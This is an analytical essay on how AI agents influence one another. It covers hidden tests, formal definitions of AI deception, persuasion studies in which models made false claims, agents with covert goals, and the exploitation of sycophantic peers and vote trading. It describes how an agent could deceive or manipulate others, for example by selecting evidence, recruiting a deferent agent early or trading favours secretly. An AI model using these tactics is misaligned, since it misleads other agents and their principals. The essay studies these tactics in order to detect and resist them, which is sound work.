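Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a speaker facing a rational target can do no better than commit openly to a test. Hiding the test can therefore benefit the speaker only if the target has false beliefs about how the speaker gathered its evidence. This seems the best reason for judging a hidden test more harshly than an open one, although the speaker's reports may be equally true in both cases.

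In practice, a target may only partly trust the speaker. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* models this with a central bank that either issues its official report or, with some probability, releases whatever message the country's leader wants. A firm has to decide how much to invest without knowing which has happened. In the database vote, if B thinks there is an 80% chance that A follows its announced design and a 20% chance that it posts a favourable result regardless, A has to design a stricter test that lets a bad X pass only 2 times in 7. B then still accepts X 60% of the time. But once B's trust falls below 4/7, or about 57%, even a test that never errs can't persuade B.

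Medical research deals with this problem by requiring commitment. Major biomedical journals won't consider a randomised trial unless the researchers registered it publicly before enrolling any subjects. A forum for agents could similarly require them to post a benchmark script before running it. This would also make omissions visible. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider a speaker who may withhold its result but can report only what is verifiable, to a target who knows which test it ran. The possible outcomes are the same as when the speaker has to report everything, because the target can treat silence as bad news. Selective truth works on targets that don't know what is missing. If B knows that the script contains 20 queries and A posts 13 wins, B can ask about the other seven.

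### Lying and deception by a language model

A hidden test misleads B without saying anything false, so a definition of deception has to cover more than false statements. A model lies if it asserts something it believes is false in order to make the target believe it. It deceives if it intentionally causes a false belief, by lying or by other means. A lie that nobody believes is therefore a failed attempt at deception. An evaluator applying these definitions to a language model has to establish what the model asserted, what it appears to believe and what it gains if the target is misled.

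Definitions of AI deception differ in how much they require of the model's own beliefs. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, require only that an AI systematically cause false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. A 2025 survey with the same main title emphasises gain, describing systems that cause false beliefs for their own benefit. It takes its formal definition from signalling theory, as used to study deception in animals, which can't report what they believe.

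Such definitions suit the agent trained only on agreement, which may have no view on what is true. But they may also cover malfunctions. If a bug in A's script makes every benchmark favour X, A will systematically cause false beliefs while pursuing its task, and it is unclear whether it does so "in pursuit of" anything other than the truth.

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use a stricter definition that Ward developed with other colleagues. It infers beliefs and intentions from behaviour alone:

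1. An agent *believes* a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the statement is false.
2. An agent *intends* an outcome if it would no longer mind switching to another strategy once that outcome was guaranteed anyway.
3. Agent S *deceives* agent T about a statement if S intentionally causes T's decision, T falsely believes the statement, and S doesn't believe it.

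Their example is a small war game. S is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only S knows which. S either defends or retreats. T sees this and decides whether to attack, which it wants to do only if S is weak. S gets 2 points if T does not attack, and 1 point for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak. In one equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy, S always defends and T attacks only if S retreats. A weak S earns 2 points by defending and would earn only 1 by honestly retreating.

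When a weak S defends, all three conditions for deception hold. T holds back, as it would if it had seen S was strong, and it would have attacked if it had seen S was weak, so T falsely believes S is strong. S intends T to hold back, because if T were certain to hold back anyway, a weak S would retreat and collect 3 points. S doesn't believe it is strong, because it would defend whether it was strong or weak.

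The definition requires that S not believe the statement, but not that S believe it is false. It therefore covers careless falsehoods as well as lies if they are meant to sway the decision, such as when an agent falsely claims that X passed a test without knowing whether it did. The definition also seems to cover the open lenient test. When X is bad and the test favours it, B accepts X and so acts as though it had observed that X is good, while A would push for X either way. But it seems wrong to say that A deceived B, because B knew the odds and accepted a 50% risk of error. This problem arises because the definition treats belief as all or nothing. The hidden test is clearly deceptive, because a trusting B falsely believes that A's benchmark was strict.

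Sahbane and colleagues used this definition to train agents not to deceive. One method removes S's ability to affect T's decision during training. It produced honest play in the war game, but S learned nothing in a second game where it could score only by passing information to T. The other method checks each candidate strategy and rejects the deceptive ones, and it found the best honest strategy in both games. Both games last one move, and the researchers could check every possible situation, which may not be feasible for real conversations.

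### Testing what a model believed

To tell a careless falsehood from a knowing one, an evaluator needs evidence of what the model believed when it made the claim. The evaluator can check the model's input. If the text A received included the log of the failure, A had the means to know that its claim was false, though it may have overlooked the entry. The evaluator can also ask the same model the same question in a fresh conversation where nothing depends on the answer. If the model says there that X fails the consistency test but tells the group that X passes, ignorance is an unlikely explanation.

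Behavioural tests follow the definition of belief more closely. The evaluator can rerun the discussion, as in the test for carelessness, with a log in which X sometimes fails. If A reports a pass with both logs, its claim doesn't depend on the facts. That shows an absence of belief, but not that A noticed the failure and decided to hide it. A would give stronger evidence that it was hiding something if it claimed that X was reliable but chose Y whenever it picked a database for its own module.

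The simplest test of whether a model knew a claim was false is to ask it. After each run, Smith and colleagues asked the influencer whether it had made any statement it believed to be false. Influencers acknowledged between 18% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 100% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) of their false claims. An admission is fairly good evidence that a claim was knowingly false, although a model might also confess because the question implies wrongdoing. A denial is harder to interpret, because the model may have believed the claim, may be lying again, or may be unable to reconstruct why it made the claim. Any measure that requires an admission will therefore find more deception in models that admit it than in equally dishonest models that deny it.

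The difference between careless and knowing falsehood matters because models make false claims even when nobody asks for them. In the same study's review scenarios, influencers told to persuade but not to fabricate still made false claims in 57% of conversations, compared with 3.5% at baseline. The baseline conversations were mostly shorter, which gave fewer chances for error. Smith and colleagues also note that honest errors become more common under any instruction to influence. The 57% therefore indicates that pressure to persuade makes models less accurate, but it is not a rate of lying.

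### Facts and accuracy in political persuasion

The best measurements of how persuasion and accuracy interact come from studies in which AI systems argued with people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, talked to one of 19 language models for two to ten turns, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers instructed the model to argue for a set position using one of eight randomly assigned strategies. They measured the effect of the conversations against a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

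Offering facts and evidence was the most successful strategy, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Strategies from campaigning, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, were less persuasive than that instruction. The researchers also counted the checkable factual claims in more than 91,000 conversations. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between experimental conditions.

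The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A search-enabled model rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of claims as more accurate than not. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, that share was 62%, compared with 78% under other instructions. This version was 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower. Training a second model to choose the most persuasive of several candidate replies made open models 2.3 points more persuasive and 2.2 points less accurate. In the conditions that the researchers' analysis identified as the most persuasive, models made about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30% (six or seven) were inaccurate. The average was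 5.6 claims per conversation, of which 16% (about one) were inaccurate.

The false claims may not be what persuaded people. In one arm, the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information, and it was no more persuasive than under the ordinary instruction to use facts. Across all conditions, the number of inaccurate claims didn't predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. They take this as some evidence that inaccuracy is a byproduct of making more claims. However, the fabrication instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so that arm was a weak test and can't show how well a carefully constructed lie would work.

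Newer experiments by the same group support the importance of volume. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive than even champion debaters who had practised against them. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to the length and speed of the debaters' replies, the number of claims fell to about 12 and the advantage over those debaters disappeared. Because the limit changed length and speed as well as the number of claims, this result doesn't isolate the effect of the facts themselves.

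Across 13 conditions, the total number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness and the number of accurate claims explained 75%. This difference is modest with so few conditions, but what participants said about their partners is consistent with it. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up (correlation 0.05), and people felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers contacted the participants again. The AI systems' effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

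These claims mostly belong in the middle of the honesty scale. Few of the models had instructions to fabricate, and the researchers didn't establish what the models believed, so it's unclear how many of the false claims were made carelessly and how many knowingly. The fact-checks also couldn't detect selective truth. A model that listed 25 accurate points for one side of a debate and none for the other would get a perfect score.

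It is unclear whether the results carry over to targets that are agents. An agent can read 37 claims as easily as 12, and it may have tools to check them, which people in a chat window usually lack. The reviewers that repeated unverifiable claims about a deployment show that an agent won't necessarily question what it can't check.

### True statements with a hidden goal

Honest persuasion requires reasons that the influencer believes are true and relevant. Akbulut and colleagues also require transparent goals. By that definition, even the model they told not to deceive couldn't have been using purely rational persuasion, however accurate it was, because its goal was covert. The information cards that the control group read also favoured one option, so the study measured what the model added to selective truth and had no neutral presentation for comparison.

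An agent with a hidden goal can deceive others about its own stake while giving them accurate evidence. Suppose design X would use large amounts of storage that A's operator sells, and A posts its full benchmark results without mentioning this. The statement that X is faster on 13 of the 20 queries is still true, and A has deceived nobody about it. But if the others assume that A has no stake in the outcome, they are mistaken, and if A keeps quiet to keep their trust, the formal definition classes this as deception.

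The hidden goal makes little difference to the vote when the others can see and check all the evidence. It matters more when they see only part of the evidence, because they need to know how A chose that part. Suppose a test favours X 90% of the time if X is good and 30% of the time if X is bad. A favourable result is then three times as likely if X is good (a likelihood ratio of 3). If A ran one test and posts a favourable result, B's estimate of the probability that X is good rises from 30% to 56%, and B accepts X.

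Now suppose A is an advocate that runs three tests and posts one that favours X if there is one. A will have a favourable result to post 99.9% of the time if X is good, but also 65.7% of the time if X is bad. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.5, so the same true post should raise B's estimate only to 39%, and B should reject X. By posing as a neutral tester, A wins a vote it wouldn't have won if B had known how A selected the evidence.

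An advocate with a declared role can select evidence without deceiving anyone, because its audience knows to discount what it hears and ask for the rest. Often somebody else also has a reason to supply the missing evidence. In American courts, prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused under *Brady v. Maryland*, a Supreme Court ruling that Kamenica and Gentzkow discuss. In the scheduling scenario used by Smith and colleagues, each agent negotiated a meeting time for its own user, and neither had reason to think the other neutral. But in their research-forum scenario, one agent had a hidden objective of redirecting a colleague's project, and the colleague had every reason to read its posts as advice from a collaborator. Smith and colleagues didn't score individual messages for false claims in that scenario, so the posts that redirected the colleague may have been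 true.

One objection to a duty of disclosure is that every agent has an operator with interests, so a forum full of declarations would help nobody. A narrower duty would cover only goals that would change how a reasonable target weighed the message, such as the sale of storage in A's case. Disclosure may also fail to make targets cautious. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. Those labels disclose who wrote a message rather than what its author wants, but people may ignore a declared interest just as easily. An agent that knows how many tests A ran could calculate the discount, as B does in the example.

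## Flattery and the exploitation of agreeable peers

Two of agent A's options in the database vote add no evidence about the designs. A can praise B's judgement before asking for B's vote, or it can ask D, which usually defers to others, to endorse design X first. Both depend on how the targets react, so it is easy to confuse the influencer's behaviour with the target's traits. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) introduce sycophancy as "excessive agreement or flattery to gain favor", which is something an influencer does, but then measure how readily debating agents give up correct answers, which is a trait of the target.

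Four things need separate names:

- *Flattery* is a tactic. The influencer praises the target for the sake of the effect, as when A tells B that nobody in the group understands databases better and then asks for its vote.
- *Sycophancy* is a disposition. D tends to agree with whatever it reads, whoever wrote it and whether or not anyone praised D.
- *Exploitation* is a choice the influencer makes in view of that disposition. A picks its targets, the order in which it approaches them or its wording because it expects them to give way.
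- *Ingratiation* is the influencer's own agreement, which it offers in order to be liked. A supports C's plan for naming the tables, which it considers poor, so that C will be well disposed when the vote comes.

Praise isn't always flattery. If B has been right about the last nine database questions, A gives the group a reason to listen to B by saying so. Similarly, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement as sycophantic only when a model endorses something that the context calls for it to correct or resist. The paper's LLM judge therefore assesses whether a claim is valid before it assesses the model's reply. It matched the majority of human labellers on 92% of 299 examples. By this standard, D isn't sycophantic when it accepts a sound benchmark, but it may be if it accepts an unsound one just as quickly.

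### Ingratiation or a habit of agreeing

Ingratiation is hard to tell from sycophancy because both produce the same message. If A writes that C's naming plan is excellent, it may be courting C, or it may praise every plan. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) lists reasons for agreement including social harmony, deference to authority, uncertainty, strategic compliance and conflict avoidance. Two models with the same sycophancy score may therefore need different remedies.

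An experimenter can distinguish strategic flattery from a habit of agreeing by varying what A stands to gain. Suppose copies of A review the same weak plan 200 times when C has a vote on the database and 200 times when C has none. If A praises the plan in 80% of the runs with a vote and 78% of those without, it has a habit of agreeing. If the figures are 80% and 35%, A's agreement depends on C's vote. Asking A about the plan in a fresh conversation, as in the test for knowing falsehoods, would also help. C's apparent expertise has to stay the same, since a reviewer might reasonably defer more to an expert.

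Even the 80% and 35% result wouldn't show that A had planned anything, since training that rewarded A for winning over agents that had votes could produce the same pattern. A developer would still need to find out whether the cause was a hidden goal or a fault in the training rewards.

### Why language models defer

Recent evidence suggests that people's preference for agreement contributes less to sycophancy than is usually thought. The usual explanation is that developers train models on people's preferences between pairs of responses, and people prefer responses that agree with them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three sets of human preference data and found that the preferred response was more agreeable than the rejected one somewhat more often than it was less agreeable, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. These gaps were often largest where agreement was appropriate.

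Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. After instruction tuning, in which a model learns from examples of good answers, the models' sycophancy scores were at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Before either stage, when the models had learned only to continue text, they sided with the user's stated opinion about 71% of the time on one benchmark. Some of the sycophancy therefore seems to come from ordinary human writing.

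Automated grading can increase inappropriate agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an LLM judge turn values such as supportiveness and social harmony into grading criteria, and trained a small model on the resulting scores. Its rate of inappropriate agreement was about 3 points higher than that of a model trained on criteria that played down the same values. The researchers chose values likely to have this effect, so the result shows a possible mechanism but is weak evidence of how large the effect usually is.

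These studies concern agreement with users, so extending their findings to peers is partly conjecture. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) suggests that training models to be agreeable may be one reason agents concede too early when negotiating with each other. The findings are more likely to extend to peers because software often puts other agents' messages where a user's message would normally go. A model that has learned to accommodate whoever writes there may accommodate a peer as well.

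Several peers who agree can put more pressure on a model than a single peer. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) first had a model complete a factual statement correctly, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. Scripted peers then unanimously gave a wrong answer, such as Rome. Three peers changed the model's answer in 8% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B, 25% for Gemma-4-E4B, 39% for Qwen3.6-27B and 90% for Llama-3.1-8B. A single peer rarely changed it (0–10%). Adding peers didn't always increase the effect, since Gemma gave in to three peers more often than to five. Llama's figure isn't strictly comparable with the others, because only Llama received the peers' statements as a user's message.

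Status and a confident tone matter too. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) reports that who supposedly holds a belief, such as human experts, friends or other language models, can outweigh the information in it. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) notes that cues such as "professor" or "expert" make models more deferential. An agent can easily produce these cues. A can write that senior engineers favour X, or state its view with complete certainty, without learning anything more about databases.

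### What debates between models show

The best evidence on deference between agents comes from debates in which several models answer a question, read each other's answers and may then revise their own. The three studies below measure how readily agents defer, not the tactics of an influencer, because no agent in them had a hidden goal or was told to persuade the others.

Yao and colleagues formally define an agent as sycophantic if it agrees excessively with another agent, "prioritizing harmony over fulfilling its designed communication objectives". A sycophantic debater abandons a correct answer to match another agent's wrong one, and a sycophantic judge echoes an answer because it is polished or confidently phrased, despite substantive errors. Because the definition depends on the agent's role, a concession that counts as sycophantic in a debater could be appropriate for an assistant whose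 job is to carry out a decision.

Yao and colleagues had groups of two or three agents, using Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B, debate multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks for five rounds. Among debates that began in disagreement with at least one agent correct, they counted how often the group failed to end in unanimous agreement on the correct answer. Two agents without a judge failed in 80–86% of these debates on common-sense questions and 55–63% on harder academic ones. Settling each disagreement by tossing a coin would fail half the time. The failures include debates that ended in disagreement, so the rates reflect agents refusing to change their answers as well as agents giving in. Groups of three failed less often, at 27–52%, and beat the best single model by 2 to 7 points on the academic questions.

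To connect these failures to sycophancy, Yao and colleagues had GPT-5-mini score how much each debater echoed the others, from 0 to 100. Across the settings they tested on common-sense questions, debaters that abandoned correct answers more often also had higher scores (correlation 0.90). The scoring method may account for part of this correlation. GPT-5-mini could see the debaters change their answers and was instructed to look for changes made to match others without independent reasoning. A debater that drops a correct answer for a wrong one will probably look like an echo, even if a bad argument convinced it.

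Their other experiment is more informative because it directly changes how agreeable the debaters are. Prompts set each debater's agreeableness from 1, a "troublemaker" that readily disagrees, to 8, a "peacemaker" that puts agreement before accuracy. Groups of highly agreeable debaters typically did worst. Yao and colleagues recommend mixing the two types, although two troublemakers did best in debates between Qwen and Llama on common-sense questions. The differences were modest, at most 5.9 points between the best and worst combinations. Changing a judge's agreeableness made little difference.

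Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested whether a strong model helps weaker ones in debate. They put GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B into ten different groups of three for two rounds of debate, and compared the majority vote before and after. On common-sense questions, debate lowered accuracy in all ten groups, by between 0.8 and 8 points. On a broad knowledge test, the accuracy of a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40% to 28%. On school mathematics, six of the ten groups improved. Overall, agents changed from correct to incorrect answers more often than the reverse, and an agent was most likely to drop a correct answer when no other agent shared it.

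Wynn and colleagues tried to fix this with an incentive. Political scientists have found that people answer factual questions with less partisan bias when they can earn money for being right, so Wynn's team told the models to maximise a total payoff, with 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. This didn't significantly reduce the harmful changes, and in many cases made them more frequent.

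This result counts against the idea that the models knew the right answer and gave it up to preserve harmony, since the payoff should then have helped. If a model instead treats its peers' agreement as evidence, trying harder to be right may lead it to follow them more closely. The payoff was also only a sentence in a prompt, and ignoring it had no consequences for the model. The ordinary debate prompt may have contributed, since it told agents to use the others' reasoning "as additional advice".

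Groups can also reach wrong answers without much deference. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, ran teams of ten identical agents through three rounds on difficult mathematics and science questions, using Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B or Ministral-3-8B. They included two controls. In one, agents revised their own answers without seeing any peers. In the other, they read peers' reasoning about unrelated problems. Debate never significantly beat revising alone, and it used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Bertalanič and Fortuna identify three routes to failure:

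- *Conformity.* Agents adopted the most common answer from the previous round up to 85.5% of the time, in the case of Qwen on science questions. This figure includes adopting correct answers.
- *Fragile reasoning.* Seeing the peers' text disrupts an agent's own work. On mathematics, Ministral agents abandoned correct answers 70% of the time after reading their peers, but they adopted the most common answer only 26.5% of the time. Agreement within the team fell compared with revising alone.
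- *Loss in the vote.* At least one agent has the correct answer, but the majority picks another. In Ministral's mathematics debates, some agent was right on 53% of problems and the team on only 20.7%, a gap of 32.3 points.

Some of Ministral's apparent fragility may come from unfinished answers. A limit of 350 tokens per reply cut off so many of its answers to the science questions that Bertalanič and Fortuna raised the limit for those questions, but they kept it for mathematics. Still, the comparison shows why a wrong group decision isn't sufficient evidence of sycophancy. Someone who saw only that the Ministral team had lost a correct answer might blame deference, but the agents had mostly moved in different directions.

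### From a weakness to an exploit

An influencer could use the same findings to exploit its peers. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that in Qwen's mathematics debates, exposure to two peers produced nearly as much conformity as exposure to nine (69.4% against 73.4%). In the database vote, A might need only D and one other agent to create the impression of a majority.

Speaking early also helps. When Ni and Zou hid Qwen3.5-4B's own earlier answer from it, it gave in to three peers in 89% of cases, up from 8%. A could therefore gain by contacting D before D posts its own view. Confidence may help as well. Bertalanič and Fortuna listed peers in order of stated confidence, and agents leaned toward the one at the top. Stated confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, since Qwen agents claimed to be 98% sure on average in the mathematics debates but were right 56% of the time.

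A small calculation shows what a recruited endorsement is worth. Suppose that each agent, judging alone, picks the better design 70% of the time, and that B starts with no view. If A sincerely recommends X, B's estimate that X is better should rise from 50% to 70%. If D then reaches the same view independently, the estimate should rise further:

P(X is better, given two independent endorsements) = 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.84

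But if D endorses whatever A asks it to, D's message is equally likely whether X is better or worse, so it adds no information and B's estimate should stay at 70%. If B doesn't know about A's private request to D, the request moves B's estimate 14 points more than the evidence justifies.

It is less clear whether agents learn to do this by themselves. In the simulated social network of *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks*, persuaders choose whom to follow and whose posts to like or comment on, but their prompt advises them to "follow agents you want to influence", which partly explains their choice of targets. Training experiments come closer to showing that agents learn it themselves. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a persuader that learned from a running estimate of what its target believed. It came to diagnose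 the target before acting, which the training hadn't explicitly prescribed, and its skill carried over to unfamiliar targets. Diagnosis could mean finding out what B is worried about and addressing it, or finding out that B responds to compliments.

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) reports a similar transfer. A small Llama model trained to persuade one larger model also became better at persuading models from two other developers. The paper suggests that such persuaders don't purely exploit the particular model they trained against. That seems right, but many models tend to defer, so a persuader that had learned to exploit this shared tendency would transfer just as well. Testing whether a persuader relies on deference requires changing the messages themselves.

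### Keeping the argument and removing the cue

An experimenter can test the effect of a social cue by removing it from a message, keeping the argument, and checking whether the target still agrees. Suppose agent A sends agent B a message containing benchmark results, praise for B, a claim that a senior engineer prefers X, and a note that C and D have already voted for X. The experimenter runs copies of B on each version of the message 200 times. The results favour X in half of the conditions and Y in the other half, but A always recommends X. The invented figures below show how often B votes for X.

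| Version of A's message | Results favour X | Results favour Y |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 92% | 70% |
| Praise removed | 91% | 67% |
| Status claim removed | 90% | 58% |
| Votes of C and D hidden | 86% | 31% |
| Only results and recommendation | 84% | 12% |

When the results favour X, B mostly votes for X with or without the cues. The second column shows that the cues can outweigh the evidence, but an experimenter who tested only the first case would miss this and conclude that B follows the evidence. Hiding the other votes lowers B's support for the worse design by 39 points, and removing the status claim lowers it by 12. Removing the praise lowers it by 3, but with 200 runs per version, a difference of less than about 9 points could easily be chance. In this example, A's flattery is an attempt at manipulation that barely works, and most of the effect comes from the visible majority.

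The version without any cues is necessary because cues can substitute for each other. If praise and a status claim were each enough to persuade B, removing only one would change nothing, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that neither had an effect.

Replacing a cue with neutral text of similar length is safer than deleting it. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's mathematics test, Ministral teams that read reasoning about unrelated problems scored 31.3%, compared with 48.3% for teams that revised alone. If irrelevant text can lower scores by 17 points, part of any difference between two versions of A's message may come from their length or layout.

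The test can also be reversed by keeping the cue and removing the argument. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) includes a condition in which the user objects to an answer without giving any reason. Llama-3.1-8B gave way on 38.6% of the usable questions, Mistral-7B on 10.7% and Gemma-2-9B on 0.8%. Since the objection includes no argument, a high figure is fairly direct evidence of deference. *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (2026) examines whether, in multi-agent groups, a model's scores drift toward a peer's depending on who the peer is.

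Some deference is reasonable, since independent votes and a senior engineer's opinion provide evidence. The experimenter can therefore add a version in which B learns that D voted for X at A's request. If B's support for X doesn't fall, B is counting votes without considering how much evidence each one provides.

All of this is evidence about B. To find out whether A exploits deference, the experimenter has to vary the targets. Suppose D's record shows frequent deference in some runs and independence in others, and E's shows the opposite each time. If A consistently writes first to whichever agent defers, and the two are otherwise alike, A is selecting targets for deference. If A always writes to D first, it may be working down a list.

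### Influence without trying

A sincere agent can gain as much influence as one that exploits its peers. Suppose A has no stake in the outcome, studies the results, concludes that X is better and says so with great confidence. B, C, D and E adopt its view, and the same thing happens in the next ten votes. A now has the most influence in the group, and a monitor that ranked agents by influence gained would put it first, even though it flattered nobody, recruited nobody and withheld nothing.

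The fault lies mainly in the targets, and the experimenter can check this by having E post A's message in A's place. If E wins as many votes, the influence comes from the opening position and has little to do with A. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's teams, the other agents followed the majority even though all the agents were identical and none had anything to gain.

The count of converts may also overstate how many agents A has persuaded. Ni and Zou examined the internal activations of models that had given in to the majority and found that a model that had switched its answer to Rome, for example, could still represent Spain, the premise behind its original answer, more strongly than an unrelated country. This held in three of the four models, and in all four when the model couldn't see its own earlier answer. Ni and Zou caution that representing a premise isn't the same as believing it, but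 the result suggests that some of A's supporters have changed what they say while keeping much of what led them to their original answer.

A can bear some responsibility even when it is sincere. Stating 98% confidence when it is right 56% of the time misleads the group, and an agent could learn from its record that it is overconfident. Once A notices that the others follow its posts whether or not they are sound, continuing to speak first and with certainty starts to resemble exploitation. It could instead publish the results and hold back its recommendation until the others have voted. Smith and colleagues leave accidental influence out of their definitions, which don't settle when keeping a known advantage becomes deliberate influence.

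Changing the targets is more direct. Groups can collect all votes before showing any, keep each agent's first answer visible to it, or include a few agents that readily disagree. Developers can also train agents to resist manipulation. The scenarios in *Loyal Agents* (2026) test whether an agent still decides by its user's requirements and authorised evidence when it encounters fake reviews, sponsored rankings and false scarcity. Resistance can go too far, however. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026), a study of agents that make audit judgements, notes earlier evidence that suppressing sycophancy can make agents worse at updating on new evidence. An agent trained never to give way would keep its vote for X even after B had found a real error in the benchmark.

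## Favours, vote trading and other reciprocity

In the database vote, agent A can remind C that A backed C's caching plan, hoping that C will vote for design X in return. This is *strategic reciprocity*, which means giving support or favours to get support back. The reminder may be true, and C may understand exactly what A wants, but A's past support for the caching plan has no bearing on whether X is the better design.

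### The norm and the calculation

The sociologist Alvin Gouldner argued in *The Norm of Reciprocity* (1960) that almost every society has a rule that people should, at a minimum, help those who have helped them and not injure them. The psychologist Robert Cialdini made this rule one of the main principles of persuasion in his book *Influence* (1984), partly because it works on people who never asked for the favour. He describes a 1971 experiment by Dennis Regan in which an actor posing as a fellow participant brought some people a soft drink they hadn't asked for, and later tried to sell raffle tickets to everyone. Those who had received a drink bought about twice as many tickets as those who hadn't.

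A strategic agent repays favours only while it expects more to come, whereas someone who follows the norm of reciprocity repays even a stranger they will never meet again. Language models learned from human text, which is full of repaid favours, so a model may follow the norm without calculating whether it will benefit.

Game theorists study the strategic version with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In every round, two agents each choose to cooperate (say, by backing the other's proposal) or to defect. An agent's payoff in that round is one of four numbers:

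- T, the temptation, if it defects while the other cooperates
- R, the reward, if both cooperate
- P, the punishment, if both defect
- S, the "sucker's payoff", if it cooperates while the other defects

Since T > R > P > S, defecting gives an agent a higher payoff in any single round, whatever the other agent does. Cooperation can last only if future rounds matter enough. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of the next round's payoff relative to this round's. If agents discount the future only because the relationship may end, δ is the probability of another round.

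Suppose each agent cooperates until the other defects once, and then defects for ever. Permanent cooperation is worth R + δR + δ²R + ..., which adds up to R/(1 − δ). An agent that cheats now gets T once and P in every later round. Cooperation therefore holds if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. At that value, cooperating and cheating are both worth 6. S doesn't appear in the threshold because an agent deciding whether to cheat first doesn't expect to be cheated.

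The condition shows when favour-trading *can* last, but two agents that always defect are also in equilibrium, however much they value the future. The threat of retaliation fails if the injured party doesn't carry it out, or if the agents know which round is the last, because nobody can punish a defection in that round.

Both problems appear in simulated markets where language models trade. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) reports that when reputation was the only safeguard, every seller planned to exploit the end of the game. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), repeated dealings did little to keep sellers honest because the language models acting as customers didn't punish dishonesty.

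### Who could accept the whole deal

Favours between agents differ in what the people and agents affected know about them. One way to compare these favours is to ask whether each party would still accept the arrangement if it knew all the details. The table applies this test to four kinds of exchange. A *principal* is the person or organisation an agent acts for.

| Exchange | Example | The two agents | Their principals | Others affected |
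|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open exchange | A tells the whole group that it will test C's module if C tests A's | Yes | Yes | Usually, and they can object if not |
| Unrequested favour meant to create a debt | A repairs C's script unasked, then asks for C's vote | A would; C only if it would have agreed to the price beforehand | C's principal probably not | No, if they expect votes to follow the evidence |
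| Support traded without the principals' knowledge | A and C approve each other's code unread so that both meet their deadlines | Yes | No | No, if they use the code |
| Mutual promotion | A and C give each other's forum posts top ratings whatever their quality | Yes | Only if they don't mind misleading others | No |

The unrequested favour is the hardest to judge, because sincere help looks the same at the time as help given to get something in return. A may have backed C's caching plan because the plan was good. An experimenter could check whether A backs equally good plans from agents that have no vote, as in the test for strategic flattery. If A does, it probably didn't back the plan to get C's vote, though reminding C of the favour is still irrelevant to the choice of database.

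A secret trade between two agents might benefit both their owners. But the agents would then lose little by telling their owners about it, so secrecy is some evidence that an owner would object. Mutual promotion is different because it depends on concealment. A top rating from C raises A's standing only while readers believe that C would have rated a bad post low.

### A vote trade among three agents

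Openness doesn't guarantee that everyone accepts a deal. Suppose agents A, B and C work for three different owners and decide by majority vote how to use a shared server. Proposal 1 gives A's project priority, and proposal 2 gives B's project priority.

| | A | B | C | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal 1 | +3 | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Proposal 2 | −1 | +3 | −3 | −1 |
| Both pass | +2 | +2 | −6 | −2 |

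If each agent votes for its own owner's interest, each proposal fails by two votes to one. If A and B agree, without lying to or tricking anyone, to support each other's proposals, both pass. A and B gain 2 each and C loses 6, so the group loses 2 overall.

The bargain is a prisoner's dilemma. If B keeps its word and A doesn't, only proposal 1 passes, so A gets 3 and B gets −1. The payoffs are therefore T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1, and the threshold for δ is 1/3. If similar proposals keep coming up, A and B can sustain the trade without a written agreement as long as the chance of another round is at least that high. A secret ballot wouldn't stop them in a group this small, because both know that C votes against both proposals, so each can work out the other's vote from the result.

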